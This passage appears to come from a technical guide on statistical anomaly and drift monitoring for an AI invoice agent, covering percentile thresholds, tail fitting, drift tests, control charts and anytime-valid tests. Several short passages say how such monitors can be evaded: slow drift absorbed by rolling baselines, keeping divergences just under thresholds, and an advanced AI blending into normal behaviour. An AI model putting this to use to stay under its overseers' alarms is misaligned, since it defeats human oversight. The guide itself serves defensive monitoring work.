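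Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The 1% is an average over many teams that each collect their own calibration set, and any one team has to live with the set it got. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the alarm rate that a team will actually experience. With ℓ = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, rounding down this time, it is

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

With 1,000 calibration tasks and α = 1%, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, a standard choice for proportions, and has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A team running 1,000 tasks a day might therefore get 5 false alarms a day or 17, and the number will stay at about that level until the team recalibrates. Bates and colleagues warn that the rate could still exceed 1.5% with 1,600 calibration points, and their formula puts the chance of this at roughly 3%. With 30,000 tasks,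 the range narrows to between 0.9% and 1.1%.

A team that needs more certainty can raise the threshold. If it uses the 995th smallest of 1,000 values, usually about 70 records, the formula gives a better than 90% chance that the true alarm rate is at most 1%. The average alarm rate is then only 0.6%, so the team gives up some detection. Bates and colleagues go further and correct all p-values at once, so that the guarantee holds for every threshold a team might choose later. In one of their examples, with 1,000 calibration points, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

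### Estimating very rare thresholds

Suppose the company wants to suspend the invoice agent automatically when it reads an extreme number of records, and can tolerate one mistaken suspension in 10,000 tasks. A month of data contains only about three tasks that extreme, too few to set the threshold reliably, but extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. The best-known paper applying it to monitoring is *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017).

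Their method starts from a theorem about tails. Choose a high level t and look only at the values above it. For most common distributions, the amounts by which those values exceed t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like:

P(X − t > y, given X > t) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ determines how large a typical excess is. The shape γ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. A positive γ means a heavy tail in which huge values remain possible, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative γ means that the values have an upper limit. Because this technique, known as peaks over threshold, fits a curve to many excesses, it can estimate thresholds beyond anything in the data. If N of the n observations exceed t, the threshold that a new value should exceed with probability q is

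z = t + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

For the invoice agent, take a month of 30,000 tasks and set t at the 98th percentile, 56 records. About 600 tasks exceed it. A good fit has σ ≈ 11.5 and γ ≈ 0.065. For q = 1 in 1,000, the formula gives

56 + (11.5/0.065) × (0.05^(−0.065) − 1) ≈ 94 records

which matches the true value. For 1 in 10,000 it gives about 129, and the truth is 128. The fit is this close because the example has a smooth distribution and ideal estimates of σ and γ. With a real sample of 600 excesses, the 95% margin on the second threshold is roughly ±13 records, compared with about ±18 for the plain empirical percentile. The improvement is welcome but modest.

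Siffer and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SPOT, for streaming peaks over threshold:

1. Collect an initial batch of about 1,000 observations and set t at its 98th percentile.
2. Fit σ and γ to the excesses by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable, and calculate the alarm threshold z.
3. If a new observation exceeds z, raise an alarm and leave the observation out of the model.
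4. If it lies between t and z, add its excess to the collection, refit σ and γ, and recalculate z.
5. If it is no greater than t, just increase the count of observations.

SPOT assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution never changes. DSPOT (the D stands for drift) allows the typical level to move. It subtracts from each new value a moving average of the last d observations that did not trigger an alarm, then runs SPOT on the difference. Subtracting the average helps with a gradual rise in workload, but the average would also follow the attacker who raises the record count by 5% a week.

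In the original experiments, SPOT's threshold on simulated bell-curve data moved closer to the correct value as data accumulated, and the size of the initial batch eventually made little difference. Siffer and colleagues also used SPOT to look for scanning attacks in recorded network traffic, calibrating it on 1,000 values from one day and testing it on the next day's traffic. SPOT detected 86% of the malicious flows and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless ones.

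DSPOT did less well on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, where peaks tended to rise above the trend early in the data and fall below it later. DSPOT keeps every past peak, so its upper threshold stayed too high after the change. The threshold for an invoice agent could likewise stay too high after a quarter-end full of unusually large disputes. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, which would turn the tail model into a rolling one.

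### What later work found about tail fitting

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) provides the best check on whether these methods deliver the target alarm rate. Asadi combined several features into a single anomaly score, fitted a Pareto tail to the scores of normal training data, and measured the false-alarm rate on normal data held back from training. The tests used seven public datasets, including network connections, mammograms and handwriting, with between 3 and 64 features each. On the five datasets with at most 16 features, a target of 1% produced rates between 0.96% and 1.14%, and a target of 0.1% produced rates between 0.01% and 0.16%.

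Alarm rates were too high on the two larger datasets. With 36 features, they were 1.78% and 0.38% for the two targets. With 64 features, they were 4.13% and 1.21%, the second of which is twelve times its target. Asadi attributes this to the model that produces the scores, which describes normal data poorly when there are many features. Asadi did not test targets too rare to estimate directly from the data, which are the main reason to fit a tail. The good results are therefore little evidence that a 1-in-10,000 threshold estimated from 1,000 tasks would be accurate.

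Choosing the starting level t remains difficult. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that if t is too low, the fit includes ordinary values that do not follow the Pareto shape, and if t is too high, too few excesses remain. It also describes DSPOT as only a slight relaxation of SPOT's assumption that the distribution does not change. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) compared several automatic ways of choosing t on simulated data. Every method's errors grew as it extrapolated further beyond the sample, and so did the differences between methods.

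Siffer and colleagues' defaults of 1,000 observations and a 98% starting level leave only about 20 excesses, which seems low. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) keeps the 98% level but requires at least 30 excesses, or about 1,500 observations. Its target alarm rate is 1%, however, and an ordinary percentile of 1,500 values could estimate the threshold for that rate directly. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses SPOT but multiplies its threshold by an extra factor, so q no longer gives the expected alarm rate unless that factor is 1.

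DSPOT did poorly in *Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, which ran 71 algorithms on 976 datasets. It ranked 23rd by average AUROC among the 25 methods that handle a single measurement and need no training data. It also took more than an eighth of a second per observation, although that is fast enough for an agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day. The ranking is a little unfair to DSPOT, because many of the anomalies were changes in rhythm or pattern, which a detector of extreme single values is unlikely to catch, and the comparison did not check whether DSPOT's alarm rate matched its target. Still, a team that adopts DSPOT should not expect it to find much besides extreme values.

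For most agent measurements, an ordinary or conformal percentile at 1% is easier to defend than a fitted tail. Tail fitting makes sense when a false alarm would be very disruptive, as with automatic suspension, and the team has several hundred excesses to fit.

### Alarms on many measurements at once

The previous section recommended watching more than the record count. Suppose the team tracks 20 independent measurements and sets each threshold at its own 99th percentile. A normal task stays below all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, so the share of tasks that raise at least one alarm is

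1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The reviewers would get about 182 flagged tasks a day instead of 10, without anything having gone wrong.

The Bonferroni correction divides the target rate by the number of measurements. If the target is to flag at most 1% of tasks overall, each of the 20 measurements gets a rate of 0.05%. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and 20 × 0.05% = 1%. The correction has the advantage of being valid whether or not the measurements are independent.

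The correction weakens detection because it raises the threshold for records read from the 99th percentile (64 records) to the 99.95th (about 104). If a fault tripled the number of records the agent reads, about 45% of the affected tasks would exceed the old threshold, but only about 14% would exceed the new one. The team also needs much more data, since a conformal threshold at 0.05% requires at least 1,999 observations, which would take two days to collect for invoices and nearly three months for disputes.

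The Bonferroni correction leaves part of the alarm budget unused when measurements are correlated. Token count and cost per task are nearly the same number in different units, so giving each its own share adds almost nothing. If all 20 measurements were perfectly correlated, the monitor would raise one alarm every two days instead of the ten a day the team had agreed to review. It helps to drop near-duplicates or to divide the budget unequally, perhaps with half for unfamiliar email recipients and the rest spread over the other measurements, as long as the rates still add up to 1%.

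Another option is to combine the measurements into one score and set a single threshold at its 99th percentile. The overall alarm rate is then 1% by construction, however the measurements are related. The familiar three-standard-deviation rule doesn't work for a combined score. As Asadi explains, an ordinary observation with d independent measurements typically lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 36 measurements that is six, so a limit of three flags practically everything. Asadi instead uses the 99th percentile of the distance itself, which for 64 measurements is about 9.7 standard deviations. A combined score also makes alarms harder to explain, because a reviewer has to work out which measurement caused the unusual total.

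Some teams may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the total number of alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected value of that share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the day's m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the tasks with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls this rate with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

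The procedure needs a long history, though. With 1,000 tasks a day, α = 10% and 1,000 past tasks for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is too large to pass unless k is at least 10. The procedure therefore flags either no tasks or at least ten, so it would miss a single extreme task on an otherwise ordinary day. With 30,000 past tasks, it would flag a single task that exceeded all of them. A "false discovery" here means a flagged task that came from the usual distribution, so an unusual but harmless task, such as the first invoice from a very large customer, counts as a correct alarm.

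### An alarm rate says nothing about harm

All of these methods control how often alarms occur on data similar to that in the window. If the invoice agent had been emailing customer files to a stranger throughout the window and continued afterwards, it would still raise about ten alarms a day.

Asadi's results show that a threshold's false-alarm rate reveals little about the share of anomalies it catches. Judged by false-alarm rates alone, the thresholds would have seemed sound on all three of the datasets described here. On the mammography data, the threshold with a 1% target had an actual false-alarm rate of 1.08% and caught 34% of the anomalies. On one set of handwritten digits, the rate was 1.12% and the threshold caught 19%. With a 0.1% target, the threshold caught 1% of the anomalies in those digits but all of the anomalies in a set of web connections.

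The share of alarms that matter also depends on how common harm is, which the percentile doesn't measure. Suppose one invoice task a day is harmful and reads three times the usual number of records. It has about a 45% chance of exceeding 64 records, so reviewers see about one harmful task every two days, among roughly 20 harmless ones. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) tested detectors on a benchmark where the share of anomalies ranged from 0.1% to 69.2%, and reports that a fixed percentile from training data fails badly outside a narrow part of that range. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tested thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles and concludes that a team has to tune the choice of percentile with feedback from operations.

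Harmful behaviour may not be extreme. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a hypothetical banking agent that makes a series of transfers, each below the limit for a single transfer. After four operations, the distribution of its tool use differs from a baseline of 100 earlier operations by about 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085. The fifth operation also passes every check on individual requests, but a rule written to recognise split-up transfers blocks it.

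An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, considered anomaly detection the best available way to find new threats. But the expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour. The study's interviews also suggested that in cybersecurity, hand-written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automated anomaly alarms. For the invoice agent, a fixed rule against paying unapproved bank accounts would catch wrong payments that no percentile threshold on the record count could detect.

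## Detecting that behaviour has changed

A percentile threshold applies to one task at a time, so a 5% rise in the invoice agent's record counts barely changes its alarm rate. Changes this small are easier to detect in groups of tasks. A team can compare two windows, such as this month and last month, or update a running score every day and raise an alarm when the score passes a limit.

### Comparing record counts in two windows

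The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a numerical measurement in two windows. Let F₁(x) be the share of tasks in the old window that read at most x records, and F₂(x) the same share in the new window. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For windows of n and m independent tasks, the limit at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), so an unchanged agent would exceed it in 5% of comparisons.

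A 5% rise in the invoice agent's record counts gives a D of about 0.039. If the team compares single days of 1,000 tasks, the limit is 0.061 and the test will usually miss the rise. With 30,000 tasks in each window, the limit drops to 0.011, and a rise of only 1.4% is enough to reach it. That rise would move the median from 20 records to 20.3, a change too small to be worth investigating.

Banks have the same problem when they check whether their customers still resemble those used to build a credit model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank would reject the hypothesis of no change at any usual level. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would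 be if nothing had changed, and with enough data even a tiny difference is very surprising. Since no agent behaves identically from one month to the next, a team should first decide how large a change matters. It might investigate only when D exceeds 0.076, which corresponds to a 10% rise in record counts.

The test is also poor at detecting changes in the tail. If the largest 1% of tasks began reading ten times as many records, D could not exceed 0.01, because the other 99% of tasks would be unchanged. A D of 0.01 is below the limit even with 30,000 tasks in each window.

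### Comparing the mix of tools

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs values with a natural order, which tools don't have. Suppose 70% of the invoice agent's calls are database queries, 20% are emails and 10% are payments, and in the latest 1,000 calls the shares are 66%, 24% and 10%. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the observed number of calls to each tool, O, with the expected number, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = 40²/700 + 40²/200 + 0 ≈ 10.3

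With three tools, any value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. With only 200 calls, the same percentages would give 2.1, which is not significant. With 100,000 calls, a shift of half a percentage point from queries to emails would give 16.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new shares p are from the old shares q, without reference to the number of calls:

KL = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

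The KL divergence for the invoice agent is about 0.007 bits (the unit when using base-2 logarithms). When changes are small, χ² is roughly 1.39 × n × KL, where n is the sample size, so the divergence is essentially the chi-squared statistic with the sample size divided out. The divergence becomes infinite if the agent calls a tool that it didn't call in the old window.

Divergence from old to new differs slightly from divergence from new to old. The population stability index, or PSI, adds the two, as *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, explains:

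PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The invoice agent's PSI is about 0.01. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

Neither version of the rule accounts for the sample size or the number of categories. Suppose the team sorts disputes into ten groups by record count and looks at two days' worth (48 disputes). Chance alone will produce an average PSI of about 0.19. With 30,000 tasks, chance contributes almost nothing, but the median record count has to rise by about 17% before the PSI reaches 0.1. The rule is therefore too sensitive for disputes and not sensitive enough for the agent as a whole. Like Kullback–Leibler divergence, PSI is infinite when a category is empty in only one window.

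Du Pisanie and colleagues propose using effect sizes, which don't grow with the sample. For each category, they divide the change in share by √(q(1 − q)), then average the results using the old shares as weights. They suggest treating a result above 0.1 as practically significant. The credit example scores 0.01 and the invoice agent's new mix of tools 0.08. They also discuss the overlap between the two distributions, Σ min(p, q), which is easy to explain to a manager. For the invoice agent, it is 96%. A team using either measure has to check separately that its sample is large enough to trust.

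Most of these measures give little weight to rare tools. A fivefold rise in a tool's share of calls, from 0.1% to 0.5%, would add only about 0.006 to the PSI. For a tool that can move money, it is safer to have a separate alarm on its call count.

### Comparing many measurements at once

Each measurement can look normal even when the relationship between them has changed. Suppose the invoice agent used to email outsiders only after simple invoices, and now emails them after reading many records. The distribution of record counts and the share of tasks with an outside email could both stay the same.

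Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this. It starts from a similarity score k between two tasks, which is 1 if all their measurements are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. A common choice is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between the tasks and s is a scale that the team chooses. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both windows come from the same distribution, old tasks resemble new tasks as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero. To set the limit, software shuffles the tasks between the two windows many times, recalculates MMD after each shuffle and takes the 95th percentile of the results.

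MMD can miss a change if s is poorly chosen, because all tasks look alike when s is too large and none do when it is too small. Adding irrelevant measurements also makes a real change harder to detect. The result doesn't show which measurement changed. Comparing two windows of 30,000 tasks each requires 900 million similarity scores between old and new tasks, plus the scores within each window. Shuffling is valid only if tasks are interchangeable, so invoices that arrive in related batches will cause too many false alarms.

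### A divergence monitor for agents

*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, published in April 2026, applies Kullback–Leibler divergence to agents. Its monitor, RiskGate, compares the last 200 tool calls with a reference mix of calls, and the last 300 transaction outcomes with a reference mix of outcomes. It blocks the agent's action if either divergence exceeds its threshold. It adds a small count to every category to keep the divergences finite.

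RiskGate sets its thresholds by simulation. It draws 5,000 artificial windows from the reference mix, calculates the divergence of each and takes the 99.5th percentile, because a Bonferroni correction splits the 1% false-alarm rate per check between the two channels. Unlike the PSI rule of thumb, the simulation accounts for the window length and the number of categories. With three kinds of operation, the threshold is about 0.04 bits for a window of 200 calls and about 0.08 bits for 100.

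The 1% applies to a single check, but RiskGate checks the divergence continually. If the invoice agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day, they fill 25 separate windows of 200. With a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in each window, the chance of at least one from tool calls is about 12% a day, and checking after every call makes it higher. The simulation also treats calls as independent. The paper offers a correction for correlated data in its test for bias against groups of customers, but doesn't apply it to these thresholds.

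RiskGate also combines three measures of an agent's condition into one index, fits a straight line to the index's last 50 values and predicts when the index will reach zero. In a worked example, one measure is about 180 operations from its limit, but the index is predicted to reach zero in 1,219 operations because the other two measures are steady and keep the average up.

The RiskGate paper acknowledges that an attacker who understood the thresholds could keep both divergences just below them, and it calls formal guarantees against this an open problem. It also notes that RiskGate cannot detect a change in amounts or recipients if the mix of tools stays the same. The paper gives a detailed design but reports no measured detection or false-alarm rates, so RiskGate's performance is unknown.

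### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

Suppose a team runs a test at the 5% level on each day's tasks. Even if the agent never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

and over a year a false alarm is all but certain.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect while monitoring AI judges (models that grade other models' outputs). One detector compared a rolling window with a baseline at the 5% significance level and repeated the test at every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. When there was a real change, the detector seemed to catch it quickly, but its alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

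Continuous monitors are better judged by how long they run before raising an alarm. The documentation for the statistical software SAS defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before an alarm. A good monitor has a long average run length while nothing has changed, and a short detection delay, which is the average time from a change to the alarm.

The unit used to count false alarms also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in an answer at which a model starts making things up. Its answers have about 120 tokens, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of answers, the detector can raise only about one in every 10,000 tokens. Similarly, when an invoice agent checks for drift after every tool call, each call is another chance for a false alarm.

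### Control charts

Factories have used control charts for a century to detect changes in a production line. A control chart for the invoice agent can plot a daily score, z, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that day's median record count to the reference median, divided by the standard error of the median's logarithm. For 1,000 independent tasks, that standard error is 1.25 × 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.02, so a z of 1 means the day's median is about 2% above the reference. If the agent hasn't changed, z averages 0.

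The Shewhart chart, the oldest kind, raises an alarm whenever z is above 3 or below −3. If nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm once every 370 observations on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by a maker of statistical software. The intervals vary a great deal around this average, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 39 observations.

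A Shewhart chart uses only the latest day's value, which makes it slow to detect small changes. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new value with the previous average. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each day's value exceeds the reference after subtracting an allowance, and never falls below zero.

| Chart | Daily update | Alarm | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a lasting 2% rise |
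|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | None | z beyond ±3 | 370 | 44 |
| EWMA | E = 0.2z + 0.8 × previous E | E beyond ±0.99 | About 500 | About 10.5 |
| CUSUM | S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5) | S above 5 | 465 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM figures are from SigmaXL and cover a pair of sums, the one in the table and a mirror image that detects falls. The allowance of 0.5 is half the shift the chart is meant to detect, which is the usual choice. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 would reduce false alarms by a factor of about 2.7 and add about two days to the delay. In the earlier example, the merger raised the median from 20 to 30 records, and all three charts would detect that on the first day.

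A CUSUM that starts at zero is slow to raise an alarm if something is already wrong when monitoring begins, for instance after a model update. It can be given a head start by setting its initial value halfway to the alarm limit. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the average delay for the same shift from 10.4 to 6.4 samples, and shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 to 430. The head start has little effect if nothing is wrong, according to JMP, another statistics package. For other settings, *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software that calculates run lengths for EWMA and CUSUM charts, including when the average drifts gradually.

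These figures assume independent, normally distributed values. *KAISEN* (2026) shows that a standard limit can be unreliable on other data. It used a CUSUM chart to track how a clinical model's errors differed between patients with different insurance, in 16 runs on each of three cohorts. With the limit at six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. It therefore recommends no default limit, and advises teams to choose a target false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the chart on their own data.

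*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) chooses each detector's limit by testing a range of them only on conversations without drift and keeping the most sensitive one that meets the target false-alarm rate. Testing the limits matters because the detectors read a moving average of the last 20 turns, so neighbouring averages share most of their data and the textbook run lengths don't apply.

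*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* monitors agents with a separate CUSUM for how surprising each kind of measurement is, so several mildly odd steps can add up to an alarm before the agent finishes its task.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

A control chart needs a reference value. The Page–Hinkley test manages without one by comparing each value x with the average of all values so far, x̄. It keeps a running sum

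m = previous m + (x − x̄ − δ)

and raises an alarm when m has risen more than λ above its lowest point. Here δ is an allowance and λ a limit, as in a CUSUM. Since new data enters the average, a lasting change gradually becomes part of the comparison.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own window. For a measurement between 0 and 1, it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

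ε = √( (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

it reports a change and discards the older data. In this formula, n is the total number of values and δ is the tolerated error, such as 0.01. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change.

The correction for testing so many splits makes ADWIN less sensitive. With 1,000 tasks in each part and δ = 0.01, the averages must differ by almost 12 percentage points before ADWIN detects a change. Implementations often use a tighter formula that accounts for how much the data varies. ADWIN also deletes the older data when it detects a change, so a team that wants to measure its agent's total drift later needs to keep a copy elsewhere.

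### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that an ordinary test becomes invalid once software checks its own results partway through and acts on them. Time-uniform tests, also called anytime-valid tests, allow constant checking. Many use an e-process, which is easiest to understand as a gambler's bankroll.

The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the bankroll will not grow on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process by this property: its expected value is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 1/α:

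P(bankroll ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the alarm is set at 100 units, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1%, even if software checks the monitor after every task.

For the invoice agent, one can bet on whether each task reads more than 20 records, which half of them should. Let X be +0.5 if it does and −0.5 if it doesn't. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* gives a rule that multiplies the bankroll after each observation by

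exp(λX − λ²/8)

where λ is the size of the bet and can depend only on past data. With λ = 0.16, a task above 20 records multiplies the bankroll by 1.08 and any other task multiplies it by 0.92. If half of tasks are above 20, these cancel out on average. If record counts rise by about 5%, so that 54% of tasks are above 20, the bankroll reaches 100 after about 1,440 tasks, or a day and a half. In practice the gambler would need somewhat longer to learn how much to bet.

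A confidence sequence does the same job with intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% probability of covering the true value at every moment simultaneously, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one moment chosen in advance. The monitor raises an alarm when the interval excludes the reference value. The common normal-mixture version is at least one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval, so the monitor needs more data to detect the same change.

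A gambler who has lost money during a year of stable behaviour needs time to win it back after a change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, address this by starting a new bankroll at every observation and tracking either the sum of the bankrolls or the largest one. Their method doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, and it guarantees a minimum average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that an alarm limit of A gives an average run length of at least A, and at most an m/A chance of a false alarm in the first m observations. With one check a day and A = 3,650, a team would wait at least ten years on average for a false alarm, and have at most a 10% chance of one in the first year.

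*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method by Shekhar and Ramdas that needs no reference value. It uses confidence sequences that run forwards from the start of the data and backwards from the latest data, and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent.

*Who Drifted* found that an e-process kept false alarms within its target without calibration data and detected every kind of drift tested. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test also met the target but missed a subtle drift in which the judge became more lenient. However, the paper was testing its own method, and its streams were shorter than a year of agent logs.

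Time-uniform tests can still flag trivial changes. If the true median was 20.1 records when the team stored it as 20, an e-process will eventually flag the difference as drift. The team can avoid this by testing a looser hypothesis, such as that at most 52% of tasks exceed 20 records. The allowance in a CUSUM has a similar purpose.

### A rise of 1% a day

Suppose the invoice agent's median record count stays at 20 for a month, then rises 1% a day for 90 days and levels off at 49, about 2.4 times the starting value. The team has 1,000 independent tasks a day with no weekly or seasonal pattern, and the spread of the logarithms of the counts stays at 0.5.

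One monitor uses the original threshold of 64 records. Another recalculates the 99th percentile every day from the previous 30 days.

| Day | Median | Alarms per 1,000 tasks, original threshold | Alarms per 1,000 tasks, rolling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 | 27 | 42 | 20 |
| 60 | 36 | 129 | 20 |
| 90 | 49 | 296 | 20 |
| 120 | 49 | 296 | 10 |

The average task in the rolling window is 15.5 days old, so the window's typical record count is about 14% below the current count. This gap stops growing once every task in the window dates from the rise, so the alarm rate settles near 2%. By day 90 the rolling threshold has climbed to about 137 records. By day 120 all the tasks in the window date from after the rise, and the alarm rate is back to 1%.

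The original threshold produces alarms on 30% of tasks by day 90. But the alarm rate takes a month to quadruple, because the threshold is applied to each task separately.

A CUSUM on the daily median is much quicker. With the original median as a fixed reference, z rises by about 0.5 a day. After the allowance of 0.5, the first five days add roughly 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 to the sum, bringing it to the limit of 5. The CUSUM raises an alarm after about five days, give or take a day for random variation, when the median is still only 21 records.

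Other tests of grouped data do nearly as well here. A Shewhart chart with the same fixed reference would take five or six days on average to detect the change, Page–Hinkley with the same allowance and limit would take about six, and ADWIN, applied to the share of tasks with more than 20 records, about eight.

### How real data weakens the result

Five days is a best case because it assumes that tasks are independent. If neighbouring tasks have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the true standard error of the daily median is about one and a half times as large. A team that ignored the correlation would get a false alarm about once a month instead of once every 15 months. If it used the true standard error, it would detect the rise in about seven days.

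Weekly patterns cause more trouble, because if the median on Mondays is 15% higher than on other days, the CUSUM will raise an alarm on most Mondays. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays fixes this, but quarter-ends are too rare to treat the same way. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends control charts, change-point detection and trend analysis, with baselines that cover peak hours and seasonal variation.

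Days also differ for reasons that sampling-error formulas omit, such as which customers happen to send invoices. It is therefore safer to estimate the standard error from how much the daily medians vary over a stable period. That period must be reasonably long, because a reference median based on one day has a standard error of 2%, as large as the change the CUSUM is meant to detect.

### Choosing the reference

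In the example, switching between tests with a fixed reference changed the delay by about three days. Switching from a fixed to a rolling reference has a larger effect. Suppose a Shewhart chart calculates its average and standard deviation from the last 30 daily medians. Once a steady rise fills the window, each new median is about 1.76 standard deviations above the average. The slope makes no difference, because a steeper rise increases the gap and the standard deviation in the same proportion. The chart may raise an alarm in the first two weeks, while most of its window predates the change. After that, a new median has almost no chance of reaching 3 standard deviations, even if the record count doubles every week.

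Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that when behaviour shifts once and stays shifted, a chart with a rolling reference can detect the shift only while it is entering the window. Once the window contains only new behaviour, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the shift. A CUSUM with a rolling reference has the same limitation, although it retains what it accumulated while the window was filling. Helm and colleagues call this absorption of new behaviour into the reference "a property of the reference rather than of the statistic built on it".

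A CUSUM with a rolling reference would detect the rise of 1% a day, because a 14% gap is many standard errors. It would have trouble detecting slower growth, such as 0.02% a day, or 7.6% a year. The gap to a 30-day average is then only 0.16 standard errors, well within the allowance of 0.5, so the sum doesn't steadily build up. The gap to a fixed reference exceeds the allowance after 50 days and keeps growing.

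A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of whose answers changed over time. A chart with limits set from an early stretch of the simulation raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, even though nothing was wrong. A chart based on the latest 200 rounds mostly stayed within its limits. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the charts used coordinates fitted to the whole simulation, including rounds after each alarm. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes independent observations from a stable distribution, which neither their simulation nor real agents provide.

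The choice of test still matters. The rolling threshold in the example raised the number of daily alarms from 10 to 20, and a chart of that number would have shown the change. A test can also find a trend within the rolling window. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* tests for one by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from a flat line and checking how often this produces an equally strong trend. Over 30 daily medians, a rise of 1% a day is about 24 times the standard error of the slope. Once the rise has been over for a month, no test that uses only the latest 30 days can find it.

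Running both comparisons therefore makes sense. An alarm against the rolling reference indicates a recent change, while an alarm against only the fixed reference indicates that behaviour changed gradually or some time ago. Later sections cover experiments in which attackers exploit a moving reference, and ways to use a fixed one to limit the total shift.

### Finding the cause

None of these tests identifies why behaviour changed. Besides the changes to models, prompts and tools described earlier, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the retrieval system, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift. Any of these could raise the invoice agent's record count by 1% a day.

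Sometimes only the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Every customer then has an extra credit enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Similarly, a new version of the logging software might count one database query as two. If an AI judge scores the agent's work, the judge may have drifted, a problem *Who Drifted* addresses.

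Logs alone may not be enough to identify what caused a failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work on tracing failures in multi-agent systems after the fact, in which the best results identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time.

A practical first check is to run the current agent on a stored set of old invoices. If it reads more records than it used to on the same invoices, the model, prompt or tools have probably changed, and the log of approved changes may show which. If it reads the same number, the new invoices are probably different. Either a merger or an attacker's planted instructions could explain that difference, and this check can't distinguish them because both reach the agent through the invoices.

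## Updating the baseline as legitimate behaviour changes

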